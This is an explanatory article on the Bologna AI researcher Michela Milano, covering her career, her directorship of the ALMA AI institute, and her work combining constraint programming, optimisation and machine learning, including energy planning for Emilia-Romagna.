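# Michela Milano: research, the ALMA AI directorship and European trustworthy-AI networks

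## Who is Michela Milano, and what did directing ALMA AI involve?

Michela Milano is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bologna. She researches software that helps people make complicated decisions, such as where to build power plants or how to schedule jobs on a supercomputer. In February 2020 she became the first director of ALMA AI, the university's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence, which draws its researchers from more than two dozen departments. She has also held posts in national and European AI bodies, including deputy president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI). Most of the public information about her career comes from Milano or institutions that have employed her, so many of the dates and sums come from interested parties.

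### Career

Milano earned a degree in electronic engineering at Bologna in March 1994, started a doctorate there that November and finished it in April 1998. These dates and most of those that follow come from her *Curriculum Vitae*, whose latest entries are from 2024. In 1996 she spent three months at Brown University, working on automated planning and on constraint programming (solving a problem by stating the rules a solution must obey, then ruling out the values that break them). In 1998 she spent four months at ILOG, a French constraint programming software company that IBM later bought. She then spent a postdoctoral year at the University of Ferrara and returned to Bologna as a researcher in November 1999. She became an associate professor in 2001 and a full professor on 1 April 2016.

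From 2016 to 2020 Milano was editor-in-chief of *Constraints*, the main journal of the constraint programming community, and in 2024 she became co-editor-in-chief of *ACM Computing Surveys*, a much broader computer science journal. She has also advised the Italian government, in 2019 as one of 30 experts who worked on a national AI strategy and in 2021 as one of nine who prepared the government's AI programme for 2022–2024. In 2017 she founded a company, MindIT, with four postdoctoral researchers from her group. The market research firm Kantar acquired it in 2022.

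On 9 October 2024 the board of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento, appointed Milano to direct its Center for Digital Society. The selection had begun in June, according to FBK's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2024). FBK described her then as the director of ALMA AI, which helps date the end of her directorship.

### Optimisation, learning and the person who decides

Manufacturers of consumer goods pay retail chains to promote their products. One of MindIT's programs used past sales records to suggest how to divide the next period's promotional money among the chains, with a goal such as higher revenue or more units sold.

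In a very small version of that problem, with invented numbers, a manufacturer has €30,000 to spend across two chains, in blocks of €10,000. Chain A is predicted, from past sales, to bring in €30,000 of extra revenue for one block, €50,000 for two and €60,000 for three. The predictions for chain B are €24,000, €34,000 and €40,000. Machine learning makes these predictions by fitting a model to past data and using it to estimate cases that nobody has observed yet.

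The next step is optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice among those the rules permit. Here the best plan gives two blocks to chain A and one to chain B, which yields €74,000. Giving everything to A yields €60,000, one block to A and two to B yields €64,000, and everything to B yields €40,000. If a contract guarantees B at least two blocks, the €74,000 plan is no longer allowed, and the best remaining one yields €64,000. Anyone can work this out on paper for two chains, but with hundreds of products and dozens of chains there are far too many combinations to list. The difficulty is finding the best one without trying them all.

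A decision-support system proposes one or more options, shows what each would cost or achieve, and leaves the decision to a person. The person's role matters because the model contains only what somebody put into it. A manager may know something it leaves out, such as that chain A is about to close half its shops. An optimiser also picks whichever plan looks best, and a plan sometimes looks best because the prediction behind it is too optimistic, so somebody has to be able to notice the error.

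Human-centred AI is a looser term that usually means designing AI around the needs and judgement of the people who use it or are affected by it, so that they can understand, question and overrule it. Decision-support systems fit the idea fairly well, but not automatically, since a tool that leaves the decision to a manager can still give biased or unexplained advice.

"Trustworthy AI" has a more exact meaning in the European Union. In April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines that defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with the laws that apply to it. Ethical AI respects principles such as fairness and human autonomy, even where no law requires it. AI must also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm when it fails. The experts considered all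 three necessary, so a hiring tool would not qualify if it marked down older applicants or broke whenever the format of a CV changed. The guidelines were voluntary and created no new legal duties.

### How ALMA AI works

ALMA AI is the Alma Mater Research Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which recent official documents shorten to Alma Human AI. Its founding rules date from December 2019. It is an interdepartmental centre that connects the work of professors and researchers who belong to their own departments. According to the University of Bologna's *Presentation*, it aims to bring together and strengthen AI research already under way across the university. The university's *Artificial intelligence*, an interview with Milano from a year after the centre opened, described it in much the same way.

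The centre's six published principles cover research excellence, multidisciplinary work, international reputation, impact, recruitment and public-private partnerships. None concerns human oversight or the rights of people AI affects. The human-centred focus is clearer in the centre's choice of subjects. Three of its eight scientific units deal with law and governance, education, and the humanities, and a fourth with health and well-being. The other four cover the foundations of AI, the hard sciences, industry, and high-performance computing (work on supercomputers). An engineer who builds a scheduling system and a lawyer who studies liability for it can therefore belong to the same institute, although this doesn't show that they work together.

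Counts of its size vary, partly because they come from different years:

| Source | Date | Departments | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bologna, presentation page | about 2020, judging by its contents | 26 | more than 300 |
| Milano's CV | 2024 | 28 | more than 500 |
| Annex to the centre's current rules | undated | 26 | not given |

The annex, the University of Bologna's *Allegato 1 al Regolamento del Centro Interdipartimentale*, is the official list of participating departments, so 26 is the safer number for the current membership. The centre may have had 28 for a while, or Milano may have counted differently. Milano's CV also lists 520 "professional staff supervised" and five support staff. The 520 are researchers who belong to departments with their own heads, so they can hardly be employees in the ordinary sense. The number of support staff is probably a better guide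 to the size of the centre's own office.

The early presentation page also says that the University of Bologna counted more than 180 projects and contracts, worth €49 million in total, from 2014 to 2019. The departments raised this money before the centre had a director, so the figure indicates how much AI research Bologna already had, not what ALMA AI added.

According to the University of Bologna's *Organisation*, the centre had three bodies besides the director during Milano's time. The board consisted of the director, the deputy director and the heads of the affiliated departments or their delegates. The director also chaired a smaller council, made up of the deputy director and the heads of the scientific units. The scientific committee only gave advice. The council chose its members, and the director convened it to discuss subjects of particular importance to the centre.

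Much of the job is ordinary administration. In June 2026, for example, a director's decree (number 57 of that year) authorised a one-year contract for a technician to run the centre's computers. The University of Bologna's *Avviso pubblico di selezione, per titoli e colloquio* (2026), the public notice for the post, offers €24,000 for roughly 1,200 hours of work. The technician is to look after the virtual machines, help build systems of AI agents, and set up software for checking fairness and assessing risk. This work supports six projects, including a laboratory agreement with Huawei and a collaboration with the city of Ravenna. The director approves the selection committee's ranking of the candidates.

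### What Milano reports building

Milano took office on 10 February 2020. By Milano's account, one result was a computing facility worth almost €1 million, which came from donations. It is in a "co-innovation lab" where the centre works with companies, including small and medium-sized ones, to increase their trust in AI solutions. The 2026 notice confirms that the centre has its own computing infrastructure to maintain, but does not state what the equipment is worth, who donated it or how many companies have used it.

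She also reports agreements with all of Bologna's IRCCS, hospitals that the Italian state recognises as research institutes. These agreements can matter a lot in medical AI, where access to patients' data and clinicians is often the main constraint, but the CV doesn't list any studies or tools that came out of them. Nor does it list any results from the "AI pills", a teaching programme for people without a scientific or technical background, which Milano says she proposed.

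There is better evidence for the joint research unit with the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research body. Milano writes that she created it inside the centre, and the University of Bologna separately describes a joint unit with the CNR's department of social sciences and humanities. At that time the university was still working out a second unit, with the National Institute for Nuclear Physics.

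The largest sum in Milano's CV is €11,497,727, the University of Bologna's 2023–2025 budget for FAIR (Future AI Research), a national research partnership that Italy funds from its post-pandemic recovery plan. Milano led Spoke 8, the FAIR research branch on "pervasive AI", which is roughly AI spread through everyday devices and infrastructure.

That number needs checking, because its last six digits match those of another budget in the same table, the €2,497,727 for StairwAI, a European project that Milano coordinated. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error in one row or the other seems more likely. The CV has other errors, such as dating the start of the degree that Milano finished in 1994 to October 1998.

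The €11.5 million listed for FAIR matters because it makes up nearly two-thirds of Milano's total research funding, which she puts at more than €18 million. The rows of the table do add up to about €18.1 million, but without FAIR they come to about €6.6 million. Only FAIR's official accounts can settle the amount, and until someone checks them, €11.5 million is best treated as Milano's own figure. Whatever the exact amount, it is a budget for the university, not a personal grant.

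### Who directs the institute now

Recent documents suggest that the director is now Andrea Omicini, a professor of computer science at Bologna. Omicini signed official acts of the centre in September 2025 and April 2026, the second time with the title "Direttore". Omicini also electronically signed the University of Bologna's notice for the technician's post on 2 July 2026, under the heading "Il Direttore".

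Some profiles still name Milano as director. The University of Bologna's undated English-language organisation page lists her in that role, with the legal scholar Antonino Rotolo as deputy. The page is probably out of date, because it lists another professor, Ugo Dal Lago, as head of the Foundations of AI unit, while the university's current list of unit heads, *Unità scientifiche*, names Milano as one of the unit's two heads. So she seems to have stayed at the institute in a scientific role after giving up the directorship.

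How and when the change happened is less clear. FBK still called Milano the director in October 2024, and Omicini was signing acts by September 2025, leaving a gap of eleven months. The centre's rules allow a director two three-year terms. Two full terms, counted to the day from 10 February 2020, would have ended in February 2026, about five months after Omicini's first known signature, so the term limit alone does not explain the timing. Milano was appointed at FBK shortly before the gap, but nothing in the documents connects her appointment to the change of director.

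The rules bar the heads of participating departments from directing the centre, yet Omicini appears to hold both roles. Omicini has headed the Department of Computer Science and Engineering since 2024, with a term that runs to 2027 according to the University of Bologna's *Andrea Omicini*, and that department is number 24 on the official list of participants. A temporary appointment or an exception in the rules may explain this. The signed acts show that Omicini was exercising the director's powers in July 2026, but an election result or a decree of appointment would be needed to establish on what basis and from what date.

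## How does Milano's research combine constraints, optimisation and machine learning?

In her early work, Milano put techniques from operations research (the mathematical study of optimal decisions) inside constraint programming solvers, so that the solvers could discard poor options sooner. Later, she and her colleagues at Bologna put trained machine-learning models inside optimisation problems to handle systems that are too complicated to describe in equations. They have also used constraints to change what a model learns.

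### Filtering and search

A constraint programming (CP) problem consists of variables, a list of possible values for each one (its domain), and rules about which values can go together. Suppose a university has to put three lectures in different time slots. Lectures A and B can each go in slot 1 or 2, and lecture C in slot 1, 2 or 3. A and B will fill slots 1 and 2, so the solver removes those slots from C's domain, which leaves slot 3. This step, called filtering, doesn't determine which slot A and B each get, so the solver then searches by trying A in slot 1 and filtering again, which puts B in slot 2. If a choice leaves a variable with no possible values, the solver goes back and tries another.

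When a CP solver has to minimise a value, such as a timetable's total penalty, it usually requires each new solution to improve on the last one it found. After finding a timetable with a penalty of 24, it requires every later one to have a penalty below 24. This rule filters very little. If the total is the sum of 40 separate penalties, knowing that it must be below 24 rarely rules out any particular slot for a lecture.

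Focacci, Lodi and Milano (1999), in *Cost-Based Domain Filtering*, used OR to get more filtering out of the cost. Their solver first solves a relaxation, an easier version of the problem that leaves out some of the rules. Leaving out rules can't make the best solution more expensive, so the cheapest solution to the relaxation gives a lower bound on the cost of the real one. The same calculation gives each value a reduced cost, which is the least that choosing this value would add to the bound. The solver deletes a value whenever

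lower bound + reduced cost ≥ cost of the best known solution.

For example, if the bound is 20 and the best known solution costs 24, a value with a reduced cost of 5 is removed, because any solution that contains it costs at least 25. A value with a reduced cost of 3 stays, because it might still lead to a solution that costs 23.

OR solvers already used this test, called "variable fixing", but usually only to improve the next bound. In a CP solver, deleting one value can trigger more filtering in every other constraint on that variable.

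The relaxation in the 1999 experiments was the assignment problem, which matches each variable to a different value at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, solves it quickly and can update the answer after a change without starting again. The hardest test was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once. The instances had at most 30 cities, and pure CP could not prove within 30 minutes that it had found the shortest tour on any of them. On one with 29 cities, a solver that used only the lower bound took 89.4 seconds, and adding the deletion rule cut this to 10.6 seconds. On the slowest of three timetabling problems, the time fell from 11.2 seconds with pure CP to 4.0 seconds with the rule. A stronger version of the filter hit fewer dead ends on that problem but needed 6.1 seconds, because the extra filtering took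 more time than it saved.

Focacci and colleagues acknowledged that specialised operations research programs were still far better at the plain travelling salesman problem. The advantage of constraint programming is flexibility. A delivery company can add a rule that some customers can only be visited in the morning, and the solver uses it with the other rules to eliminate options.

The three researchers presented related work at CP-AI-OR'99, a workshop on bringing AI and OR techniques into constraint programming. The workshop grew into the CPAIOR conference on hybrid optimisation, the general name for solvers that combine CP with OR.

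### Learning the part that nobody can write down

Cost-based filtering assumes that somebody can state how each decision affects the cost. For many systems, nobody can do this in a form that a solver can use. Michele Lombardi, Milano and Andrea Bartolini set out an alternative, empirical model learning (EML), in "Empirical decision model learning" (2017). It trains a machine-learning model on data or simulations of the system and places that model inside the optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the general form in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) is:

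- minimise f(x, z)
- subject to constraints on x and z
- with z = h(x)

Here x stands for the decisions, such as which job runs on which processor core. The variable z stands for quantities that depend on those decisions but that nobody sets directly, such as how much each core slows down when it gets hot. The function h is the learned model that predicts z from x, and f is the function to be minimised.

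EML translates h into constraints, so the solver can work backwards from a required result to the decisions that could produce it. Another approach is to treat h as a black box, which means proposing a plan, running the model to get a prediction and then trying another plan.

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. EML turns each neuron into one constraint and adds a variable for its output, which feeds the next layer. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. If another rule requires an output of at least 1.5, then a must be at least 0.75 and b at most 0.5. The solver can rule out all other values before it starts searching.

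Decision trees are easier to translate. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf. Lombardi and Milano (2018), in *Boosting Combinatorial Problem Modeling with Machine Learning*, describe an encoding that turns each path into an "if-then" rule. A made-up tree with two leaves might predict a core's efficiency from its workload score:

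- If the score is below 10, efficiency is 60%.
- If the score is 10 or more, efficiency is 90%.

If every core must reach 80%, the first rule lets the solver discard any plan that gives a core a score below 10.

### Assigning jobs to a processor that overheats

The 2017 paper's leading example was the assignment of jobs to a 48-core processor. *Optimization and Controlled Systems* (2012), by Bartolini, Lombardi, Milano and a fourth author, had already reported a full experiment on this problem. The processor was an Intel prototype, which they simulated because it did not yet have all the temperature controls they wanted to study. In the simulation, a controller checked each core every two milliseconds, slowed it down above 80°C and sped it up again below 78°C. Another program alternated hot and cold jobs on each core. Both sets of rules were known exactly, but their combined effect on 48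 cores that heat one another was too complicated to write as ordinary constraints.

The team trained one small neural network per core, each on 2,600 simulated cases. The inputs were the room temperature, the average job type on the core and the average job type on each of its four neighbours. Job type matters because jobs that compute constantly produce more heat than jobs that spend much of their time waiting for memory. Each network predicted its core's efficiency, meaning the work the core does as a share of what it would do without slowdowns. On 1,000 new cases per core, the average error was below 5% for every core.

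The optimiser then had to distribute 240 jobs, five to a core, so that the worst core did as well as possible. Bartolini and colleagues compared the full method with random allocation and with a version that had no neural networks and simply balanced the types of job. They used 20 artificial workloads and ran each one ten times, for 60 seconds a run. Averaged over the ten workloads in each group, the predicted efficiency of the worst core was:

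| Workload | With neural networks | Without them | Random allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% computation-heavy jobs | 88% | 78% | 28% |
| 85% computation-heavy jobs | 78% | 41% | 24% |

The team reported a first gain of 6–8% over the simpler version, but the figures in their table give about 9.5 percentage points. The second gain is much larger, probably because balancing job types is no longer enough when there are few cool jobs. The choice of neighbours then matters more.

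These percentages are predictions from the same networks that guided the optimiser. This is a serious weakness because an optimiser tends to pick plans whose results the networks overestimate. If 1,000 allocations would all achieve 80%, and a network's predictions can be off by five points either way, the optimiser will choose an allocation with a prediction near 85%, even though it would still achieve only 80%.

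Bartolini and colleagues argued that the smaller gain was probably real because it was about twice the average prediction error. This is only weak evidence, because they measured that error on random cases, and the optimiser does not choose allocations at random. Their preliminary tests suggested that it tended to choose allocations for which the networks' predictions were poor. They expected the larger gain to shrink in simulation too, but to remain substantial.

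Their proposed remedy was to simulate the allocations the optimiser chose, add the results to the training data, retrain the networks and repeat until the predictions stabilised. Lombardi and Milano describe related methods that account for how uncertain a prediction is as well as how good it looks. The remedy makes sense, but it requires a simulator or a real system to test new plans on. A company with only past records can't find out what an untried plan would have done.

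### Choosing hardware for AI

In *HADA*, De Filippo, Borghesi, Milano and colleagues (2022) used EML to choose what hardware to buy or rent for an AI program. The tool runs several AI algorithms on different machines and records how they perform. It then trains models to predict performance from the hardware, and an optimiser searches for the best configuration within the user's limits on budget, running time and solution quality. In EML's terms, x is the choice of hardware and z is the predicted performance.

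The team tested HADA on algorithms that manage energy systems in real time, where demand is uncertain and a late answer may be useless. They reported that they could train the models once and reuse them for different data and different limits, which is a benefit of keeping h separate from the other constraints. If the budget falls from €10,000 to €6,000, the user changes one number and keeps the learned models. There is still a risk of choosing an overoptimistic prediction, but a user can often check it fairly cheaply by renting the recommended machine for an hour and timing the program on it.

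### How slow are embedded models?

The other common objection to EML is that large embedded models take too long to solve. Even with small networks, one 240-job problem on the Intel processor had 12,823 constraints and 12,577 variables. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021), which presents a similar tool called OptiCL, reports that the 2017 paper found it computationally intractable to use a neural network for each core, with only two neurons in its hidden layer. The OptiCL comparison concerns mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables must be whole numbers, whereas the 2017 paper concentrated on other kinds of solver, including CP, for neural networks and decision trees.

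One response is to stop trying to prove that a solution is optimal. In the 2012 experiment, the solver started with a reasonable allocation and repeatedly reassigned the jobs on the worst cores, some of their neighbours and a few cores with spare capacity. It came close to its final result within about five seconds. An exact optimum would be of little use because the learned model is only approximate.

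Another option is to translate the model into constraints in a better way. Lombardi and Milano's survey covers encodings of decision trees that filter much more than the simple if-then rules but take more computation. Milano had met the same trade-off in the 1999 timetabling experiments. For deep neural networks, the survey describes work that removed some connections before solving, and other work that calculated tighter limits on each neuron's output.

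Software now does much of the translation. The EML researchers have their own library, EMLlib. *PySCIPOpt-ML* (2023), from other researchers, provides another for mixed-integer programs, and its test cases include a version of the Bologna group's processor problem.

Machine learning can also speed up the solver itself. Here the model learns about solutions, whereas in EML it learns about the system to be controlled. Spieker and Gotlieb (2021), in *Predictive Machine Learning of Objective Boundaries for Solving COPs*, trained models to estimate how good the best solution to a problem would be. On seven problems, the estimates cut the range of objective values that a CP solver had to consider by 60–88%. Unlike the guaranteed bounds used in cost-based filtering, a learned bound can be wrong and rule out every good solution. They reduced this risk by training their models to favour looser bounds.

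More recent methods predict parts of the solution. *CoCo-MILP* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to rank the yes-or-no decisions in an integer program by how likely each is to be a "yes" in a good solution. A conventional solver then searches near the network's proposal. The method reduced the gap between the solution found and the best one by up to 68% compared with traditional solvers.

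Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Early-to-Final Solution Consistency for MILP Acceleration* that solvers find most of a good solution early. In one set of workload problems, an early solution agreed with the final one on about 96% of the yes-or-no decisions. Their network therefore predicts which early decisions will last, and the solver fixes those and works on the others. With the commercial solver Gurobi, the remaining gap was 57% smaller on average than with an earlier learning method. The same network, without retraining, also cut the gap by 36% with a different solver, SCIP.

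Fixing decisions from a valid early solution guarantees that some valid solution remains, but a wrong prediction can still exclude the best one. These methods could in principle help with EML, since many learned models can be written as integer programs. However, benchmarks such as auctions and workload sharing contain no neural networks, so the results don't show how much faster the methods would solve an EML problem.

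### Using constraints to correct a model

In EML, the learned model is fixed and the optimiser works around it. Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, reverse this, so that a constraint solver changes what the model learns. Their method, Moving Targets, first trains a model in the ordinary way and then alternates between two steps:

1. The solver adjusts the training labels (the answers that the model should learn) until they obey the constraints, while keeping them close to both the original labels and the model's current predictions.
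2. The model trains again on the adjusted labels.

Suppose a model predicts an average score of 10 for one group of people and 4 for another group of the same size, exactly as in the original data, and a fairness rule allows a gap of at most 2. The smallest correction moves the targets to 8 and 6. After retraining, the model might predict 8.5 and 5.5, which is closer but still breaks the rule, so the solver adjusts the targets again. (These numbers are invented.)

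The two steps exchange only labels and predictions, so the method works with almost any model and any suitable solver. It can also handle rules about a whole population, which are awkward for training methods that process a few examples at a time. It does not guarantee that the final model will obey the rules, because the model may be unable to reproduce the corrected labels. *Iterative Supervised Learning for Regression with Constraints* (2022) presents a similar alternation for models that predict numbers, and also describes convergence as difficult to establish.

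Detassis and colleagues tested fairness on two public datasets. They used census data on 32,561 people to predict income, and data on 2,215 communities to predict rates of violent crime. Race was the protected characteristic in both. They measured unfairness by adding up the differences between each racial group's average prediction and the overall average, and required this total to be at most 20% of its level in the training data.

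The results on the training data were mixed. The score for income is accuracy, and the score for crime is R², the share of the variation that the model explains.

| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: rule met? | Crime: R² | Crime: rule met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with no fairness rule | 87% | No | 0.56 | No |
| Moving Targets with a neural network | 84% | Nearly | 0.48 | Yes |
| Correcting the labels only once | 87% | Yes | 0.48 | Yes |
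| Penalty for unfairness, with a linear model | 83% | No | 0.30 | Yes |
| TFCO, which adjusts the penalty during training | 87% | No | 0.58 | Yes |

"Yes" means that the method met the rule on average over five runs, not necessarily in each one. Moving Targets clearly beat the fixed penalty, but correcting the labels once did at least as well on both datasets, and TFCO was better on crime. Moving Targets' repeated adjustments were more useful on a different task, in which the model had to put roughly equal numbers of wines into each quality class. Moving Targets succeeded on that task, while correcting the labels once failed.

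Performance on new data matters more to anyone who wants to use such a model. On new income data, the neural network was almost as accurate as in training, but its unfairness measure was about 1.55 times as high. On new crime data, its unfairness fell by about a quarter, but so did its R². Detassis and colleagues considered this good generalisation given how far they had altered the labels. But a model that only just meets a fairness rule in training could easily break it in use, so its users would need to recheck it on new cases. The measure also covers only group averages, so a model can satisfy it while treating two very similar people differently.

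## What did these methods achieve in public policy and energy use?

The best-documented result comes from Emilia-Romagna, the Italian region around Bologna. In 2011 its government used an optimisation program that Milano helped design to compare its draft renewable energy plan with alternatives. One alternative would have produced the same amount of electricity, with the same estimated effect on air quality, for €191 million less. It is unclear whether this changed the final plan.

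The program belongs to computational sustainability, a field that uses computer science and mathematics to balance environmental, economic and social needs. Milano's other work on energy covers where to build biomass plants, how people respond to subsidies, and the power consumption of supercomputers.

### Turning an environmental assessment into equations

EU rules require public authorities to study the likely environmental effects of certain plans before carrying them out. This study, called a strategic environmental assessment, applies to regional plans for energy, transport, waste, farming and several other subjects.

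Emilia-Romagna's experts based their assessments on two tables, known as coaxial matrices. The first links activities, such as building a coal plant, to impacts, such as the emission of pollutants. The second links impacts to "receptors", the things they affect, such as air quality or human health. Each link is rated high, medium, low or none. In *Logic-Based Decision Support for Strategic Environmental Assessment*, Gavanelli, Riguzzi and colleagues (2010) used matrices covering 93 activities, 48 impacts and 23 receptors. The team included Milano and Paolo Cagnoli of ARPA, the regional environment agency.

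Experts used to do the assessment by hand, deleting irrelevant rows from a spreadsheet and looking for clusters of "high" ratings. In *Multi-Criteria Optimal Planning for Energy Policies in CLP*, Gavanelli, Bragaglia and colleagues (2014) point out that this was slow and could miss important combinations of medium and low ratings. The assessment also started only once the plan existed, when there was usually time for only minor changes.

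The 2010 study turned the ratings into numbers that an environmental expert suggested: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.75 for high. Two sets of equations then connect the plan to its effects:

- pⱼ = Σᵢ mᵢⱼ aᵢ
- rₖ = Σⱼ nⱼₖ pⱼ

Here aᵢ is the amount of activity i, such as megawatts of solar panels, pⱼ is the size of impact j and rₖ is the effect on receptor k. The coefficients m and n come from the two matrices. To assess a plan, the user enters the amount of each activity and the program calculates the effects. To get a proposal, the user leaves those amounts blank, adds limits such as a budget, and chooses a quantity to maximise or minimise, and the solver works out the amounts.

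Suppose a region wants 100 units of new energy, has €140 million to spend and cares only about air quality. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Source | Energy per MW | Cost per MW | Effect on air quality per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1 unit | €2 million | 0 |
| Biomass | 4 units | €4 million | −0.25 |

The −0.25 is the product of two medium ratings, one for how much biomass pollutes and one for how much that pollution harms the air (0.5 × 0.5). If an official proposes 20 MW of each source, the program calculates 100 units of energy, a cost of €120 million and an air quality score of −5. If the official asks for the best plan instead, the program recommends 40 MW of solar and 15 MW of biomass, which uses the whole budget and scores −3.75. More solar would exceed the budget, and less would require more biomass to reach the target.

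The solver also calculates how much relaxing a limit would improve the score. In this example, another €1 million would pay for replacing 0.25 MW of biomass with 1 MW of solar, which would improve the score by 0.0625. An official can use this figure to decide whether to ask for more money.

### Testing the model on a real plan

The first test of the 2010 model exposed an error in its matrices. The region's energy plan was meant to increase the electricity supply, but the model predicted that energy would become less available. After the team corrected the matrices, the model predicted a large fall in air quality, mainly because of new thermal power plants, and less available water, because those plants need cooling.

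Next, Gavanelli and colleagues let the solver change each activity by up to 1%, and the air quality score improved by 20.3%. This large improvement is probably a result of how the score works, and the air itself might hardly change. A receptor's score adds up helpful and harmful effects that largely cancel out. If they are +100 and −110, the total is −10. Changing each by 1% in the right direction gives +101 and −108.9, a total of −7.9, which is a 21% improvement.

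Using wind turbines to generate the same amount of energy improved the air quality score by 57%. But the solver found no way to generate more electricity without making at least one receptor worse than in the original plan, because wind turbines spoil views and the landscape is one of the receptors.

These percentages describe scores built from expert ratings, not measured pollution. Adding up the effects is also a simplification, because two plants might each take a harmless amount of water from a river but together take too much. The team built a second model that treated the ratings as probabilities and compared the two models on all 2,139 pairs of an activity and a receptor. The models agreed on whether each effect was good or bad. An expert reviewed the pairs on which they differed most and could not say which model was better for some, preferred the simpler model for others, and found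 both wrong on one. Addition therefore seems adequate as a rough guide, although the test compared the models only with an expert's judgement, not with actual environmental effects.

### The 2011–2013 energy plan

The strongest evidence of official use is Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Rapporto ambientale preliminare del Piano energetico di attuazione 2011-2013 dell'Emilia-Romagna* (2011), the regional government's environmental report on its draft plan. The report describes a decision-support system that used the coaxial matrices to generate alternatives to the draft. Every alternative had to produce as much energy as the draft and stay within a minimum and maximum for each energy source. The maximums reflected the region's potential, and most minimums were half the amount in a version of the plan with a lower renewable energy target.

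The system looked for plans that were cheap and good for air quality. These goals conflict, so it produced a set of Pareto-optimal plans, meaning plans that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. For electricity, the main options were:

| Plan | Solar panels (MW) | Wind (MW) | Biomass (MW) | Investment (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region's draft | 850 | 80 | 600 | 3,014 |
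| Lowest cost | 630 | 40 | 650 | 2,257 |
| Intermediate | 630 | 140 | 628 | 2,382 |
| Same air quality as the draft | 782 | 140 | 602 | 2,823 |
| Same cost as the draft | 848 | 140 | 591 | 3,014 |
| Best air quality | 1,204 | 140 | 530 | 4,045 |

The capacities are totals for 2013, including existing plants. The draft was not Pareto-optimal, since the region could have had the same air quality score for 6% less money, or a better score for the same money. Both improvements came mainly from building more wind power. Four of the five alternatives have exactly 140 MW of wind, which was probably the maximum the planners had set. If so, the results depend heavily on whether that limit was realistic. For heating, a similar alternative would have saved €29 million out of €728 million.

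Plans that improved air quality also tended to improve ten other receptors, including human health and water availability, but to worsen eleven others, including wildlife, landscapes and fertile soil. The report therefore favoured plans away from the extremes and singled out the two that matched the draft on cost or air quality.

Gavanelli and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the program was used to produce the regional plan. The official report supports a narrower claim, that the program at least compared alternatives with a plan that already existed. The report is dated 8 April 2011, and the draft it assessed is dated 28 March. Gavanelli (2011), in *La valutazione ambientale delle alternative del piano energetico regionale dell'Emilia-Romagna 2011-2013*, also describes the program's role as assessing and selecting alternatives. The regional government proposed the plan on 11 April, and the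 assembly's resolution on it followed on 26 July (Regione Emilia-Romagna, *Secondo piano triennale di attuazione del Piano Energetico Regionale 2011-2013*, 2011). Comparing the targets in the March draft with those in the final text would show whether the region moved towards either alternative.

### Where to build a biomass plant

A regional plan may call for more biomass power without specifying where the plants should go. Location matters because trucks burn fuel to bring in the wood. In *Sustainable biomass power plant location in the Italian Emilia-Romagna region* (Cattafi, Gavanelli et al., 2011), Milano and colleagues used maps of roads, forests and prohibited areas to choose up to five sites in each of two parts of the region. They aimed to maximise net energy, the energy in the wood minus the energy used to transport it.

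The best plans yielded about 88,500 gigajoules a year in the larger western area and 16,800 in the eastern one. Transport used only 96 gigajoules in the west and 5 in the east. When the team maximised profit in the eastern area instead, transport energy more than tripled to 17 gigajoules, but this was still only 0.1% of the energy produced.

The difference is so small because the prices in the model allow only short trips, on which even a poor choice of site wastes little fuel. Forest owners received €30 for a tonne of wood, spent €25 collecting it and wanted a profit of at least €4.50. That left 50 cents for transport, enough for 2.5 kilometres.

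Including the energy needed to build the plants made more difference, reducing the totals to about 79,000 and 14,900 gigajoules. In the model, doubling a plant's size increases the energy needed to build it by only about 74%, so a few large plants can be better than many small ones. In the eastern area, two plants produced more net energy than five.

Cattafi and colleagues also varied the prices and the efficiency of the trucks, and found cases in which the whole system made money but consumed more energy than it produced. Subsidies make this possible because they let a plant pay more for fuel than its energy is worth. The study cites Italian plants that burned palm oil from overseas as an example. A regional government could use the model to spot such a project before approving it.

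### ePolicy: from a plan to people's choices

A government can plan for 850 MW of solar panels, but much of that depends on whether households and companies choose to install them. The EU project ePolicy, which Milano coordinated from October 2011 to December 2014, tried to account for those choices. The European Commission gave it €2.6 million, according to CORDIS's *Green light for ePOLICY helping politicians make better decisions*. The regional government was one of the project's nine partners.

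Milano, O'Sullivan and Gavanelli (2014), in *Sustainable Policy Making*, set out the research programme behind the project, which combined optimisation with three other techniques:

- **Agent-based simulation** models many individual people or households and how each might respond to a policy, such as a grant for solar panels.
- **Game theory** helps to design the rules for sharing out subsidies.
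- **Opinion mining** analyses blogs and social networks to estimate whether the public would accept a plan.

Suppose the optimiser proposes 100 MW of rooftop solar, but the simulation predicts that the planned grant will lead to only 60 MW. The government could offer a larger grant, which leaves less money for everything else, or rely more on other energy sources. Either way, the optimiser can calculate a new plan. If opinion mining finds strong opposition to wind turbines, an official can lower the limit on wind and run the optimiser again.

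The planning part progressed furthest. By 2014 it had a web interface and covered 115 activities. It could also account for closing old power plants, a feature regional experts had requested. Adding this feature took some extra mathematics because closing a plant does not recover the cost of building it.

The new version also calculated emissions in physical units, which addressed one weakness of the original ratings. It multiplied the estimated amount of fuel each type of plant would burn by the pollution per unit of fuel. Some data were still too coarse. Nitrogen dioxide, for example, counted as about three times as toxic as nitric oxide, but the emissions databases combined the two. The program therefore gave best, average and worst cases, and used the worst when minimising toxicity.

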